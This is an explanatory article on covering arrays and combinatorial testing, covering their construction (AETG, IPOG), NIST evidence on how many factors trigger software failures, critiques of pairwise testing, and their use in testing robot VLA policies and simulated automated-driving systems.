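# Covering arrays for testing robot policies across scene and instruction factors

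## What is a covering array, and what would it test in a robot?

A covering array is a table of tests for a system whose behaviour depends on many conditions. Each row is a test and each column is a condition. For any two conditions, or any larger number the tester chooses, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. Software engineers use these tables, in a practice called combinatorial testing, when a program has too many combinations of settings to try them all. Robots that learn their behaviour from data pose the same problem, because the light, the clutter on the table, the position of an object and the phrasing of a command can all change between attempts.

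### Robot policies and the conditions they meet

A robot policy is a learned program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Its inputs are camera images, readings of the robot's own state (such as joint positions) and often an instruction in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy made by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and fine-tuning it to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot actions as text tokens. Older robot software splits perception, planning and control into separate modules. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on automatic pass-or-fail checks for VLAs, explains that they encode images, instruction and robot state into one shared representation. A tester therefore has no separate perception module to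 examine and has to vary the conditions and watch the robot.

Most recent policies for handling objects predict a chunk of future actions at a time. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting VLA failures, reports a chunk length of 50 actions for the original version of the model π0. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the policy predicts the next chunk. Repeating these steps produces a trajectory. A rollout is one run of a policy on one task from one starting state, ending in success or failure.

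Suppose a robot's task is to put a mug in a kitchen sink. The light may be bright or dim, the mug may stand in the middle of the counter or near its edge, other objects may surround it, the camera may have slipped, and the person may say "put the mug in the sink" or "that cup needs washing". A tester who picks ten such conditions and allows four values for each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At two minutes per rollout, including cleanup, one robot working day and night would need about four years to test one policy on this one task. Real-robot evaluation is much smaller in scale. RoboArena, which Kadam and Parsa describe, spreads the work over seven institutions and ranks policies from a little more than 600 blind comparisons.

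Ignoring the conditions is also risky. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the VLAs OpenVLA and π0 both score above 90%. Kadam and Parsa report that both fell to 0% in a variant that moved the objects slightly from their training positions. In another variant, changing the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

### Factors, levels and strength

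A factor is one thing the tester varies, such as lighting, and a level is one of the values it may take, such as dim. Lighting varies continuously, so the tester must first divide it into a few levels. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) recommend the same for software inputs in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The parts of an instruction can also be factors. *OGAM* (2026), a study of VLAs, treats them this way and covers every pairing of action with object, action with destination, and object with destination.

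A t-way combination is a choice of one level for each of t factors. For example, dim light with a distracting object on the counter is a two-way combination, or pair, and adding a paraphrased instruction makes it a three-way combination.

*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives the usual formal definition. A covering array CA(N; t, k, v) has N rows and k columns, and each entry is one of v symbols. For any choice of t columns, each of the vᵗ possible t-tuples must appear in at least one row. For a tester, N is the number of tests, k is the number of factors, and v is the number of levels per factor. The strength of the array is t. At strength one, every level of every factor appears in at least one test. At strength k, the array contains every possible row, which is exhaustive testing.

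Real factors seldom have equal numbers of levels. A mixed-level covering array lets each column have its own number of levels, v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₖ, but still requires that, for any t columns, every combination of their levels appears in at least one row. The covering array number is the smallest possible number of rows, N, for a given strength, number of factors and number of levels. Mathematicians are still working to find it for particular cases, for example in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025).

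### Three factors in four rollouts

Take the mug task and three factors with two levels each. Lighting is normal (0) or dim (1). A distractor, meaning an object that has no part in the task, is absent (0) or present (1). The wording of the instruction is the original (0) or a paraphrase (1). These make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kitchens. Four of them form a covering array of strength two, CA(4; 2, 3, 2):

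| Rollout | Code | Lighting | Distractor | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000 | normal | absent | original |
| B | 011 | normal | present | paraphrased |
| C | 101 | dim | absent | paraphrased |
| D | 110 | dim | present | original |

To check it, go through the factors two at a time. NIST counts the t-way combinations as vᵗ multiplied by the number of ways to choose t factors out of k, which here gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Each of the twelve has to have a rollout:

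| Two factors | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, distractor | A | B | C | D |
| Lighting, wording | A | B | D | C |
| Distractor, wording | A | C | D | B |

No cell is empty, so the four rows contain every pair. The array needs at least four rows, because lighting and distractor have four combinations and each rollout can contain only one of them. A few rollouts can cover many pairs because each one contains three, one for each way of choosing two factors. In the kitchen with ten factors of four levels each, there are 16 × 45 = 720 pairs, and a single rollout contains 45 of them.

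Lei, Kacker and colleagues use the same four rows as an example in *IPOG*, a paper on generating such tables. They state that these tests allow a tester to detect every failure of the system if interactions between at most two parameters trigger them all. For a robot, this guarantee also requires the policy to fail whenever the triggering combination is present, which a single rollout cannot establish.

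Suppose the policy fails only when dim light, a distractor and a paraphrase occur together, the combination 111. Rollout B combines the distractor with the paraphrase, C combines dim light with the paraphrase, and D combines dim light with the distractor, but no rollout has all three. All four rollouts succeed, so the tester sees no sign of the failure. The table 111, 100, 010, 001 also contains all twelve pairs and would have exposed this failure, though only by luck, and it leaves out the undisturbed kitchen 000. Only a strength-three array is certain to include every three-way combination, and for these three factors that means all eight rows.

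The saving returns as the number of factors grows. Colbourn gives a strength-three array for ten two-level factors with 13 rows, whereas exhaustive testing would take 1,024 tests. Software testers still often stop at strength two or three, because most recorded software failures were triggered by only one or two factors. Kuhn and colleagues call this pattern the interaction rule.

Finding the cause of a failing row takes further work. If rollout B fails and the other three succeed, no single level can be the cause, since each level in B also occurs in a rollout that succeeded. The remaining possible causes are three pairs (normal light with a distractor, normal light with a paraphrase, a distractor with a paraphrase) and the full combination 011. The rollouts 010, 001 and 111 each contain exactly one of the three pairs, so running them would distinguish the four possibilities.

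### How tools build larger arrays

Choosing rows by eye becomes unreliable with as few as four factors. Suppose we add the camera as a fourth factor, either in its usual place (0) or shifted (1), and try to stay at four rows with 0000, 0111, 1101 and 1011. NIST uses this array as an example of one that fails the check, because no row has 1 in the second column and 0 in the fourth, so the distractor is never present while the camera is in its usual place. Five rows are enough (0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110), and NIST notes that no smaller array exists.

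With dozens of factors, testers use software to search for a covering array. One family of greedy methods builds the array one row at a time, each time adding the row that contains the most combinations still missing. The best-known example is AETG, which Cohen, Dalal and colleagues developed at the telecommunications research company Bellcore and described in *The AETG System* (1997).

In the three-factor kitchen, a table with only the row 000 covers three pairs and leaves nine. Adding 001 would cover two of these (normal light with a paraphrase, and no distractor with a paraphrase), because 000 already covers normal light with no distractor. Adding 011 would cover three, so the greedy rule selects it over 001. The rows 101 and 110 then cover three more pairs each, which completes the table with four rows.

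The row 111 would also have added three pairs in that step. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of 111, six pairs remain, no further row can add more than two of them, and the table ends with five rows. To reduce the risk that a greedy choice leads to extra rows, AETG typically builds 50 candidates for each new row. It starts each candidate with the level that occurs in the most uncovered pairs, then takes the remaining factors in random order and gives each the level that forms the most new pairs with the levels already in the row. It then adds the best candidate to the table. Cohen and colleagues found that repeating the whole construction with 50 different random seeds and keeping the shortest result sometimes reduced the number of tests by another 10 to 20 per cent.

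The other main family grows the table by columns. Its original form, In-Parameter-Order (IPO), starts with every combination of two factors' levels and adds the other factors one at a time. For each new factor, horizontal growth greedily chooses a level for every existing row, then vertical growth adds rows to cover any pairs still missing. Lei and colleagues extended IPO from pairs to any strength under the name IPOG, and NIST's free tool ACTS uses this approach.

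NIST's slide set *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* works through an example with two two-level factors and one three-level factor. In the kitchen, the two-level factors would be lighting and distractor, and the tester would add wording with three levels: original, paraphrased and translated into another language.

| Row | Lighting | Distractor | Wording | Added by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | absent | original | horizontal growth |
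| 2 | normal | present | paraphrased | horizontal growth |
| 3 | dim | absent | translated | horizontal growth |
| 4 | dim | present | original | horizontal growth |
| 5 | dim | absent | paraphrased | vertical growth |
| 6 | normal | present | translated | vertical growth |

Row 4 shows the greedy choice. With dim light and a distractor already set, the original wording adds two new pairs. A paraphrase would add only one, because row 2 already pairs a paraphrase with a distractor, and a translation would add only one, because row 3 already pairs a translation with dim light. Four pairs are still missing after row 4, and two more rows cover them. The result uses six of the twelve possible rows, which is the minimum because lighting and wording alone make six pairs and each row covers only one of them.

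The size of the test set also depends on the order in which vertical growth covers missing combinations. The original IPOG took them in an arbitrary order. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015) chose the order more carefully in *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme* and got smaller test sets for many real systems. Search methods such as simulated annealing instead start with a whole set of tests and alter it repeatedly until it contains every combination. According to Lei and colleagues, these methods can produce smaller sets than AETG or IPO but usually take longer. For a robot, the extra computing time is often worthwhile, because each additional row takes minutes to run in the laboratory.

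A tester using ACTS lists the factors and their levels in a file, picks a strength and gets back a list of tests. Kuhn and colleagues do this for a program that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible platforms, and ten tests cover all the pairs of levels. The tools also accept constraints that exclude impossible combinations, such as an instruction to open an object that has no door. Excluding a combination can make the table longer. In a telephone example from Cohen and colleagues, nine tests covered all pairs of four three-level factors, but the tool needed ten after they ruled out international calls to toll-free numbers.

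### Orthogonal arrays and one-factor-at-a-time tests

Covering arrays developed from orthogonal arrays, in which every t-tuple appears equally often. A covering array requires only that each t-tuple appear at least once. The four-row kitchen table is both, since each pair occurs exactly once. In *Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a lecture on the method's history and uses, Petke mentions a 1992 paper in AT&T's technical journal that used orthogonal arrays to design real tests, and dates the move to covering arrays to the first AETG paper in 1994.

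Covering arrays can need fewer rows than orthogonal arrays when factors have different numbers of levels. In the kitchen with three wordings, an orthogonal array of strength two must contain the four lighting-distractor pairs equally often, and the six lighting-wording pairs equally often. Its number of rows must therefore be a multiple of both four and six, so it needs at least twelve, which is every possible combination. The covering array needs only six rows, but it is not balanced. Two of its three dim rollouts have a clear counter, compared with one of the three in normal light, so a tester who compares success rates in dim and normal light is partly comparing clear counters with cluttered ones.

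The more familiar method is to start from a default kitchen and change one factor at a time, which gives the rollouts 000, 100, 010 and 001. This also takes four rollouts, but it covers only nine of the twelve pairs. The three it misses are those in which two disturbances occur together. For four factors with three levels each, Cohen and colleagues count nine tests for either method. The one-factor tests cover 30 of the 54 pairs, while the covering array covers all 54.

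One-factor tests are easy to interpret. If 000 succeeds and 010 fails, the distractor caused the failure. They are also closer to normal use. Three of the four rollouts in the covering array combine two disturbances, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often the robot would succeed in normal use. Cohen and colleagues met the same objection in telephone testing, where two thirds of the calls in their nine-test plan did not go through. They recommended running the designed tests alongside tests that follow normal use.

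## Why do software testers expect failures to involve only a few factors?

The expectation comes from reports of real software failures that NIST researchers examined between 1999 and 2004. They counted how many conditions had to hold at the same time to cause each failure, a number called the order of the failure. Testers had used pairwise tables for years by then, but according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had studied how many failures needed more than two factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. That failure has order two, so any strength-two array with both settings among its levels would contain a test that exposes it.

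### Six sets of failures

The earliest data come from Wallace and Kuhn's study of 15 years of medical device recalls at the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had enough detail to show how many conditions it took to reproduce the failure. One condition was enough in 66% of these, and one or two were enough in 97%. Three recalls involved more than two conditions, and the most complex involved four.

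Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, studied two open-source programs still under development, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. They reviewed 171 Apache bugs and all 194 Mozilla bugs that the developers had marked as verified, fixed and critical. They judged the order of each bug from its written description. For example, one browser report described a subscription window that stayed blank until the user entered a search term. Kuhn and Reilly counted one condition, because the user only had to open the window to see the bug.

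For the NASA set, Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large distributed system that stores scientific data at the Goddard Space Flight Center. A fifth set, on network security, came from K. Z. Bell's 2006 doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University. The sixth concerned a module of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Researchers deliberately added ("seeded") faults to this module and then checked which tests caught them.

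The 2010 NIST tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues brings the six together. Each figure below is the percentage of failures that the given number of factors or fewer can trigger.

| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
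| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS (seeded) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The systems differ most in the share of failures triggered by one or two factors. One or two factors trigger nearly all the medical device failures but only about half of the TCAS faults, which is why the tutorial warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. In every system, at least 89% of failures involve four factors or fewer. Kuhn and colleagues also examined 3,045 reports of denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a program unavailable. They kept these separate because the reports cover a single kind of failure. One factor triggered 93% of these vulnerabilities, and none needed more than three.

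The number of factors involved in a failure can also vary within one system. Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Remote Agent, planning software that NASA flew on the Deep Space 1 probe. Tests of all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. NIST lists the six studies on its web page *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* and acknowledges that the data are "certainly not conclusive". On a later page, NIST puts the maximum number of factors involved in a failure at six, across thousands of failure reports.

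### Branches in the code

In the slides *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn explains the pattern with a device that failed when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. The program first checks whether the altitude adjustment is 0 and, if it is, whether the flow is below 2.2. The faulty code runs only when both conditions are true. Neither check involves any other setting, so a test with an altitude adjustment of 0 and a flow of 1 triggers the failure whatever the other settings are.

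Tests that change one factor at a time miss such a failure because they never satisfy both checks. With a default altitude of 500 metres and a default flow of 5 litres, changing only the altitude can get the program past the first check, but it then takes the correct branch at the second. Changing only the flow never gets it past the first check.

If most branches in a program depend on few variables, most failures should too. Kuhn and colleagues tested this premise on avionics software from five airborne systems in two aircraft models. They counted the variables in each of the 7,685 conditions in "if" and "while" statements. One variable appeared in 74.1% of the conditions, at most two in 93.7% and at most three in 98.2%, and the maximum was 19.

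Most of the recorded failures needed more conditions than a typical branch has. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple failures first, leaving the complicated ones. Kuhn's slides compare the systems by number of users, and the share of failures with a single trigger falls as that number rises: 68% for the NASA database (tens of testers), 66% for a medical device (hundreds of users), 42% for the server and 29% for the browser (tens of millions each), and 17% for the network software (hundreds of millions). This fits the explanation, but five systems that also differ in size and purpose are weak evidence. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues had found no clear difference between products in the field and projects under development.

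A vision-language-action model has no such branches for lighting or clutter. No programmer wrote "if the light is dim" into it, and its network combines all of its inputs to compute each action. The argument from branches therefore gives no reason to expect a robot policy's failures to involve only a few factors. Evidence for that has to come from experiments on policies.

### Three premises behind the guarantee

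A covering array of strength t is certain to expose every failure among its factors and levels only if every failure is triggered by a combination of at most t factors, that combination causes the failure whatever the other factors are, and the same test always ends the same way.

Nobody can know in advance the largest number of factors that will combine to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues recommend looking at the record of similar systems and adding a margin. If a long history of failures in one kind of application has never involved more than four factors, a tester might cover all five-way combinations. A tester of a new kind of system has no such history to consult.

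The premise about the other factors fails when there is masking, which happens when the level of another factor hides a failure that the triggering combination would otherwise cause. Error handling is a common cause of masking in software. For example, a form that rejects a badly typed date may stop before running a faulty postcode check.

Masking can make a covering array miss a failure that involves only two factors. Suppose the device in Kuhn's example has a third setting, a standby mode in which the program never reaches the faulty instructions. Each test is written as three digits, where a 1 in the first, second or third place means an altitude of 0, a flow below 2.2 or standby, respectively. The tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair of values. Only 110 combines a zero altitude with a low flow, and the device is running in that test, so the tester sees the failure. The tests 111,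 100, 010 and 001 also cover every pair, but only 111 combines a zero altitude with a low flow, and the device is on standby in that test, so all four tests pass.

Strictly speaking, the failure now has order three, since the device must also be running. Each additional factor that can hide a failure may add one to the strength a tester needs to be certain of finding it. Bug reports may understate the order because somebody who reports a crash is unlikely to mention that the device was switched on.

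A related problem is that a program can compute a wrong value that never shows in its output. A commenter on DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007), a blog post by the tester Michael Bolton, complains that people often enter a combination of values but don't run the program far enough to see what it does with them. Such a test counts as covering the combination but cannot reveal the failure.

Repeatability matters because a covering array may contain a given combination only once. If that combination causes a failure in half of all attempts, one test has an even chance of missing it. Software also has transient faults that are hard to reproduce, which programmers call Heisenbugs. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Mars Pathfinder, where a complex series of events left critical processes deadlocked. A tester cannot write the order of events as a column with a few levels, so Kuhn and Reilly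 expected the method to be ineffective for most real-time software and for other software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A robot rollout is such a sequence, since each chunk of actions changes what the cameras see next.

### Are reported failures representative?

Kuhn and Reilly raised the main doubt about their own counts. A bug database contains only the bugs that people found, and it does not record how hard they looked. If failures that involve only a few factors are easier to find, they will make up most of the database regardless of which bugs remain in the program.

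Some orders may also be too high, because server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings, of which perhaps only one or two mattered. Others may be too low, because browser reports often named a function that triggered the bug, which counts as one condition even if the function sets several others. Some reports gave too little information to count the conditions at all.

The reports are biased because they are not a random sample, and a larger database built in the same way would have the same bias. A random sample of 500 reports would be large enough, since if one failure in a hundred needed more than six factors, the sample would contain at least one such failure more than 99% of the time.

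Seeded faults avoid this bias because the researchers know every fault, whether or not a user would have encountered it. The TCAS study is the only one of the six with seeded faults, and it has the lowest percentages at two, three and four factors. This is consistent with bug reports favouring simple failures, though the study covers only one module and the researchers chose the faults. Tests of all five-way combinations still caught every seeded fault.

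According to NIST, several studies found that covering all four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing detected. This is better evidence than bug reports, because exhaustive testing doesn't depend on anyone noticing and reporting a bug. But exhaustive testing is possible only for programs with few combinations, so the result is weaker evidence about large systems.

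### Choosing the factors and levels

A tester has to list conditions in advance, whereas a bug report describes a condition after somebody has met it. Kuhn and Reilly considered this requirement "more problematic" than the requirement that failures involve few conditions. The same condition often appeared in several of the server's bugs, but almost every condition in the browser's database was unique. A tester who had not thought of opening the subscription window would have missed that bug with a covering array of any strength, even though that one condition was enough to trigger it.

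Two well-known software disasters were also of order one, meaning that a single factor triggered each failure. Kuhn and colleagues report that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, which made a numerical conversion fail. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the network and disabled the ship. Testing one factor at a time could have exposed either fault if the tested levels had included the new rocket's velocity or the zero.

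Continuous factors make this harder, because a tester who divides one into levels assumes that the program behaves the same way throughout each range. If the tester of the device above splits the flow into "up to 5 litres" and "more than 5 litres" and uses 4 litres to represent the lower range, the array contains the pair of zero altitude and low flow, but the test misses the failure. Finer ranges would help but require more tests. Covering all t-way combinations of factors with v levels takes at least vᵗ tests, so 100 tests allow at most ten levels per factor at strength two and three at strength four.

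The commenter on Bolton's post sees an advantage in having to make these choices, because building the table gives the tester a structure for deciding which variables and values are worth combining. Colleagues can also criticize an explicit list of levels and may notice that a value is missing. The list may still be incomplete, and a finished array has 100% coverage whether or not the important level is in it.

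### The critique by Bach and Schroeder

The best-known criticism of pairwise testing came from people who used it. James Bach distributes a free pairwise tool called Allpairs and describes combinatorial testing as one of his favourite things. But in *Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't*, Bach and Schroeder (2006) objected to the hype around the technique and to its status as a best practice. Juvvala (2013), in a tester's blog post called *Pitfalls Of Pairwise Testing*, quotes their advice to develop skill and take ownership instead.

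Bolton had written a favourable paper on pairwise testing in 2004, and the article helped to change his mind. He already had doubts from a project that was a year behind schedule, where a senior manager looked at his carefully built pairwise table and said it would impress the auditors. Bolton realised that he had spent his time on the table without once using the product. When he did use it, he found so many severe problems that the pairwise tests were a waste of time at that stage.

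Cohen and colleagues' critics in telephone testing objected that the tables neglect ordinary use, and an article on HackerNoon, a technology site, later raised the same objection. It describes a hypothetical module whose default settings 95% of people never change. The article proposes testing the defaults with every possible change to one setting, and then with every possible change to two. It also argues that the success of pairwise testing depends on the tester's understanding of how the inputs combine to affect the output.

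NIST's researchers agree with critics that covering pairs is not enough for critical software, and they recommend covering four-way to six-way combinations. Higher strength helps with failures that involve more factors, but it cannot supply a missing level or make the tests more typical of normal use. The commenter on Bolton's post defends pairwise tables more modestly. Pairwise tables are a mechanical design that nobody has optimised for realism or risk, but they are a reasonable way to start exploring possible interactions. They also give a team a stopping point to agree on when it negotiates a budget. If the tests find bugs, the team adds others aimed at the risks it has discovered.

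The proposal to change at most two settings from the default covers every pair. It has a further advantage over a compact array because it tests each pair of changes with everything else at its normal value, so no third disturbance can mask the failure. However, it needs many more rollouts. For the kitchen with ten factors of four levels, it takes one default rollout, 30 with a single change and 405 with two, or 436 in total, while a strength-two covering array needs a few dozen.

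## What happened when the method was applied to driving systems and neural networks?

Like robots, automated cars meet too many combinations of conditions for anyone to test them all. A road scene combines a road layout, weather, other vehicles, pedestrians and a manoeuvre. Since 2018, several research groups have built covering arrays over these factors and run the rows in simulators. The driving systems described below all had separate code for braking or planning, rather than a single network that turns camera images into steering, so the argument from branches in the code applies to at least part of each one.

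### From a table row to a simulated drive

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source tool that builds driving tests in two steps, and illustrates it with a small example. The factors are weather (sunny, rainy or cloudy), road (straight or a T-junction) and manoeuvre (drive straight, turn left or make a U-turn). These make 18 combinations, but a constraint rules out turning left on a straight road, which leaves 15. Those 15 contain 20 different pairs of values: six of weather and road, nine of weather and manoeuvre, and five of road and manoeuvre.

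The tool keeps a table for each pair of factors and uses an optimisation solver to find the row that fills the most empty cells. If the first row is a sunny drive straight along a straight road, the solver proposes a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which fills three new cells. Nine rows can cover all 20 pairs, one for each cell of this grid, where the entry is the type of road:

| Weather | Drive straight | Turn left | U-turn |
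|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| Rainy | T-junction | T-junction | straight road |
| Cloudy | straight road | T-junction | T-junction |

Li and colleagues call a row such as "rainy, T-junction, U-turn" an abstract scenario. A simulator cannot run it without a particular junction, exact positions and a number for the amount of rain, so the second step supplies these values to produce a concrete scenario.

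The tool first searches the map for a suitable place. It identifies a T-junction by the angles between the roads, which in one example are 181.7, 90.1 and 88.2 degrees, close to the ideal 180, 90 and 90. It then chooses a starting road from which the manoeuvre is legal, a destination, and the paths of other vehicles and pedestrians. Finally, it converts words into numerical ranges and usually picks a random value in each. For example, "cloudy" allows cloud cover between 0.3 and 1.0, rain between 0 and 0.1, and fog between 0 and 0.3.

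Tests of Apollo 6, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, showed that concrete scenarios from one row can be far from equivalent, contrary to this scheme's assumption. Li and colleagues tested only the software's planning and control, so the simulator supplied the positions of other road users. They generated the first 15 abstract scenarios at strength two and made three concrete scenarios from each. Of these 45 drives, 39 had performance problems such as abrupt braking or failure to make a simple right turn. Only five of these also involved a collision or a near miss.

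The tool then varied the drives by adding vehicles within the limits of the abstract scenario. It picked a point on the route the car had taken, such as the place where it changed lanes, and sent another vehicle to reach that point slightly before the car. If the car arrives after t seconds and the other vehicle drives at v metres per second, the vehicle has to start about vt metres from the point. The tool adjusted this distance after each simulation. Of the 273 varied drives, 130 (48%) ended in a collision or near miss, compared with 11% of the original drives.

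Many of the rows that seemed safe therefore contained dangerous scenes. But some of the 130 may not be software faults. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, a 2019 paper discussed below, warns that a sufficiently powerful adversary can cause collisions that no driver could avoid.

ComOpT won first place among more than 110 teams in a 2021 competition for testing autonomous vehicles, but its results do not test the premise that a few factors trigger most failures. Li and colleagues assumed that pairs were a sensible target. Because 39 of 45 drives showed problems, the outcomes provide little evidence about which combinations caused them. They also treated a long route as a chain of single junctions and road segments, so the table does not cover failures that build up over several junctions.

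### Searching between the levels

Three years earlier, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) had combined covering arrays with a search over continuous values. In its simulated scene, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, crosses in front of the test car and then turns back. The car used one camera, a small object-detection network called SqueezeDet, and a simple program that braked or steered away when it predicted a collision.

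| Factors | Number of factors | Levels of each |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of five other vehicles | 5 | 5 |
| Models of those vehicles | 5 | 5 |
| Colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers | 2 | 5 |
| Fog | 1 | 2 |
| Starting positions of the test car and one other vehicle, and the pedestrian's speed | 3 | 4 |

These 16 factors have 31.25 billion combinations and 2,562 pairs of levels. The ACTS tool covered all the pairs in 47 tests.

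Tuncali and colleagues gave each simulation a score instead of a pass or fail, so they could tell which successful rows came closest to failing. The score, called robustness, is roughly the distance by which the car avoided a collision, and it is negative if the car hit something. The search started from the rows with scores closest to zero, kept their colours and car models fixed, and used simulated annealing to vary the positions and the pedestrian's speed. In one row, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the test car steered around it. The search changed only the continuous values and found a version of this scene that ended in a rear-end collision.

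Because the simple controller crashed easily, the researchers looked for borderline cases, in which the car barely avoided a collision or hit something at very low speed. They compared three methods over 20 trials of 200 simulations each. Random testing did worst. The other two methods started with the 47 rows, then either chose continuous values at random, which did better, or used simulated annealing, which did best. But these two methods also concentrated their remaining simulations on the most promising rows. Running the same searches from 47 random rows would have shown how much of the gain came from covering all the pairs.

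*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) extended the same framework, Sim-ATAV, this time with a mixed-strength array. In 195 tests, the array covered all three-way combinations of the car's speed, its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed and the model of a parked car, but only pairs of the remaining factors, which were mostly colours. In *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), ACTS exports the rows to a text file and a short program runs them one by one.

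In 67 of the 195 tests, the car hit something, and in 65 a visible object went undetected for too long. Simulated annealing, with up to 300 further simulations for each requirement, found five more collisions and eight more detection failures. It started from rows that had succeeded, so these were nearby failures that the coarse levels had missed.

High speed alone may have caused some of the collisions. When the pedestrian was directly in front of the car, the car was 1.4 seconds from the collision point, and its speed ranged up to 30 metres per second. At top speed, the car has 42 metres left but needs about 56 metres to stop, even braking hard at 8 metres per second squared. It could therefore hit the pedestrian unless the pedestrian moved out of the way.

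Both studies assumed that failures usually involve only a few factors, citing the record of software failures. The 2019 paper gives an example of an interaction in the detector. The network found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and the trousers were white, it missed the car. When the researchers kept the white but changed the model of the car, it found the car and missed the pedestrian. Neither the white nor the original car model was enough on its own to make the network miss the car, so that failure involved at least two factors. One example cannot show how many failures need more than two.

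### Emergency braking at strength two and three

In 2022 covering arrays were still a minority method in this field. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) found that the most common technique for testing a whole driving system was search-based testing, which uses earlier results to choose tests more likely to expose failures. A group around Franz Wotawa at Graz University of Technology compared covering arrays directly with search-based testing.

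Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020), in *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, developed a method that takes its factors from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a scene, their attributes and how they relate. A program turns each attribute into a factor and the relations into constraints. If a scene has one pedestrian, for instance, every factor that describes a second pedestrian must be empty. *On the industrial application of combinatorial testing* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's use in industry.

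In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two prototypes of automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a crash is imminent. They based the ontology on test protocols from Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety. Each scene had the test car, one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, with factors such as starting speed, position and direction. The strength-two array had 978 tests and the strength-three array had 21,418.

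They divided crashes into five types: a collision with the vehicle in front, and front and side collisions with each of the two pedestrians. For comparison, they generated ten sets of tests at random and ten with a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly recombining the tests that came closest to a crash. The table gives the average number of crashes for these two methods.

| Method | Tests per set | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
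|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2 to 4 | 34 | 3 or 4 |
| Genetic search | about 900 to 1,020 | 198 | 2 to 5 | 397 | 3 or 4 |
| Strength two | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Strength three | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The genetic search found by far the most crashes for its size, but many were repeats of a type that was easy to find. On the second system, all ten searches and all ten random sets missed the front collision with the second pedestrian. The strength-two array found it once, and the strength-three array found it 286 times.

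Part of this may be because the researchers drew the random tests by picking each level at random and discarding rows that broke a constraint. In a scene with fewer road users, many factors must all be empty, so random draws seldom produce a valid one, and most of the remaining scenes would be crowded. A covering array has to include the sparse scenes too. Its advantage here may come as much from the constraints as from the coverage of pairs.

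Tests of the first system give direct evidence about how many factors must combine to cause a crash. The strength-two array contained every permitted pair of levels but produced no collision with the vehicle in front. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same test, no pair is enough to cause that collision. The strength-three array produced it twice in 21,418 tests. This is consistent with three factors causing the collision together, but the array is so large that it also contains many combinations of four or more. Even the strength-two array contained 42% of all three-way combinations and 13% of all four-way ones.

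Klück and colleagues did not analyze which combinations caused the crashes, leaving that to later work. They also warned that their ontology omitted roads and traffic infrastructure, and that they had not compared the simulator with real driving.

### How many factors does a crash involve?

*Analysing experimental results* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, used the results of search-based tests on two emergency braking systems to examine how many parameters have to interact to produce a crash. The researchers found that critical scenarios with a high probability of a crash required interactions of at least four parameters. By that standard, pairwise tests and the strength-three array would both have been too weak.

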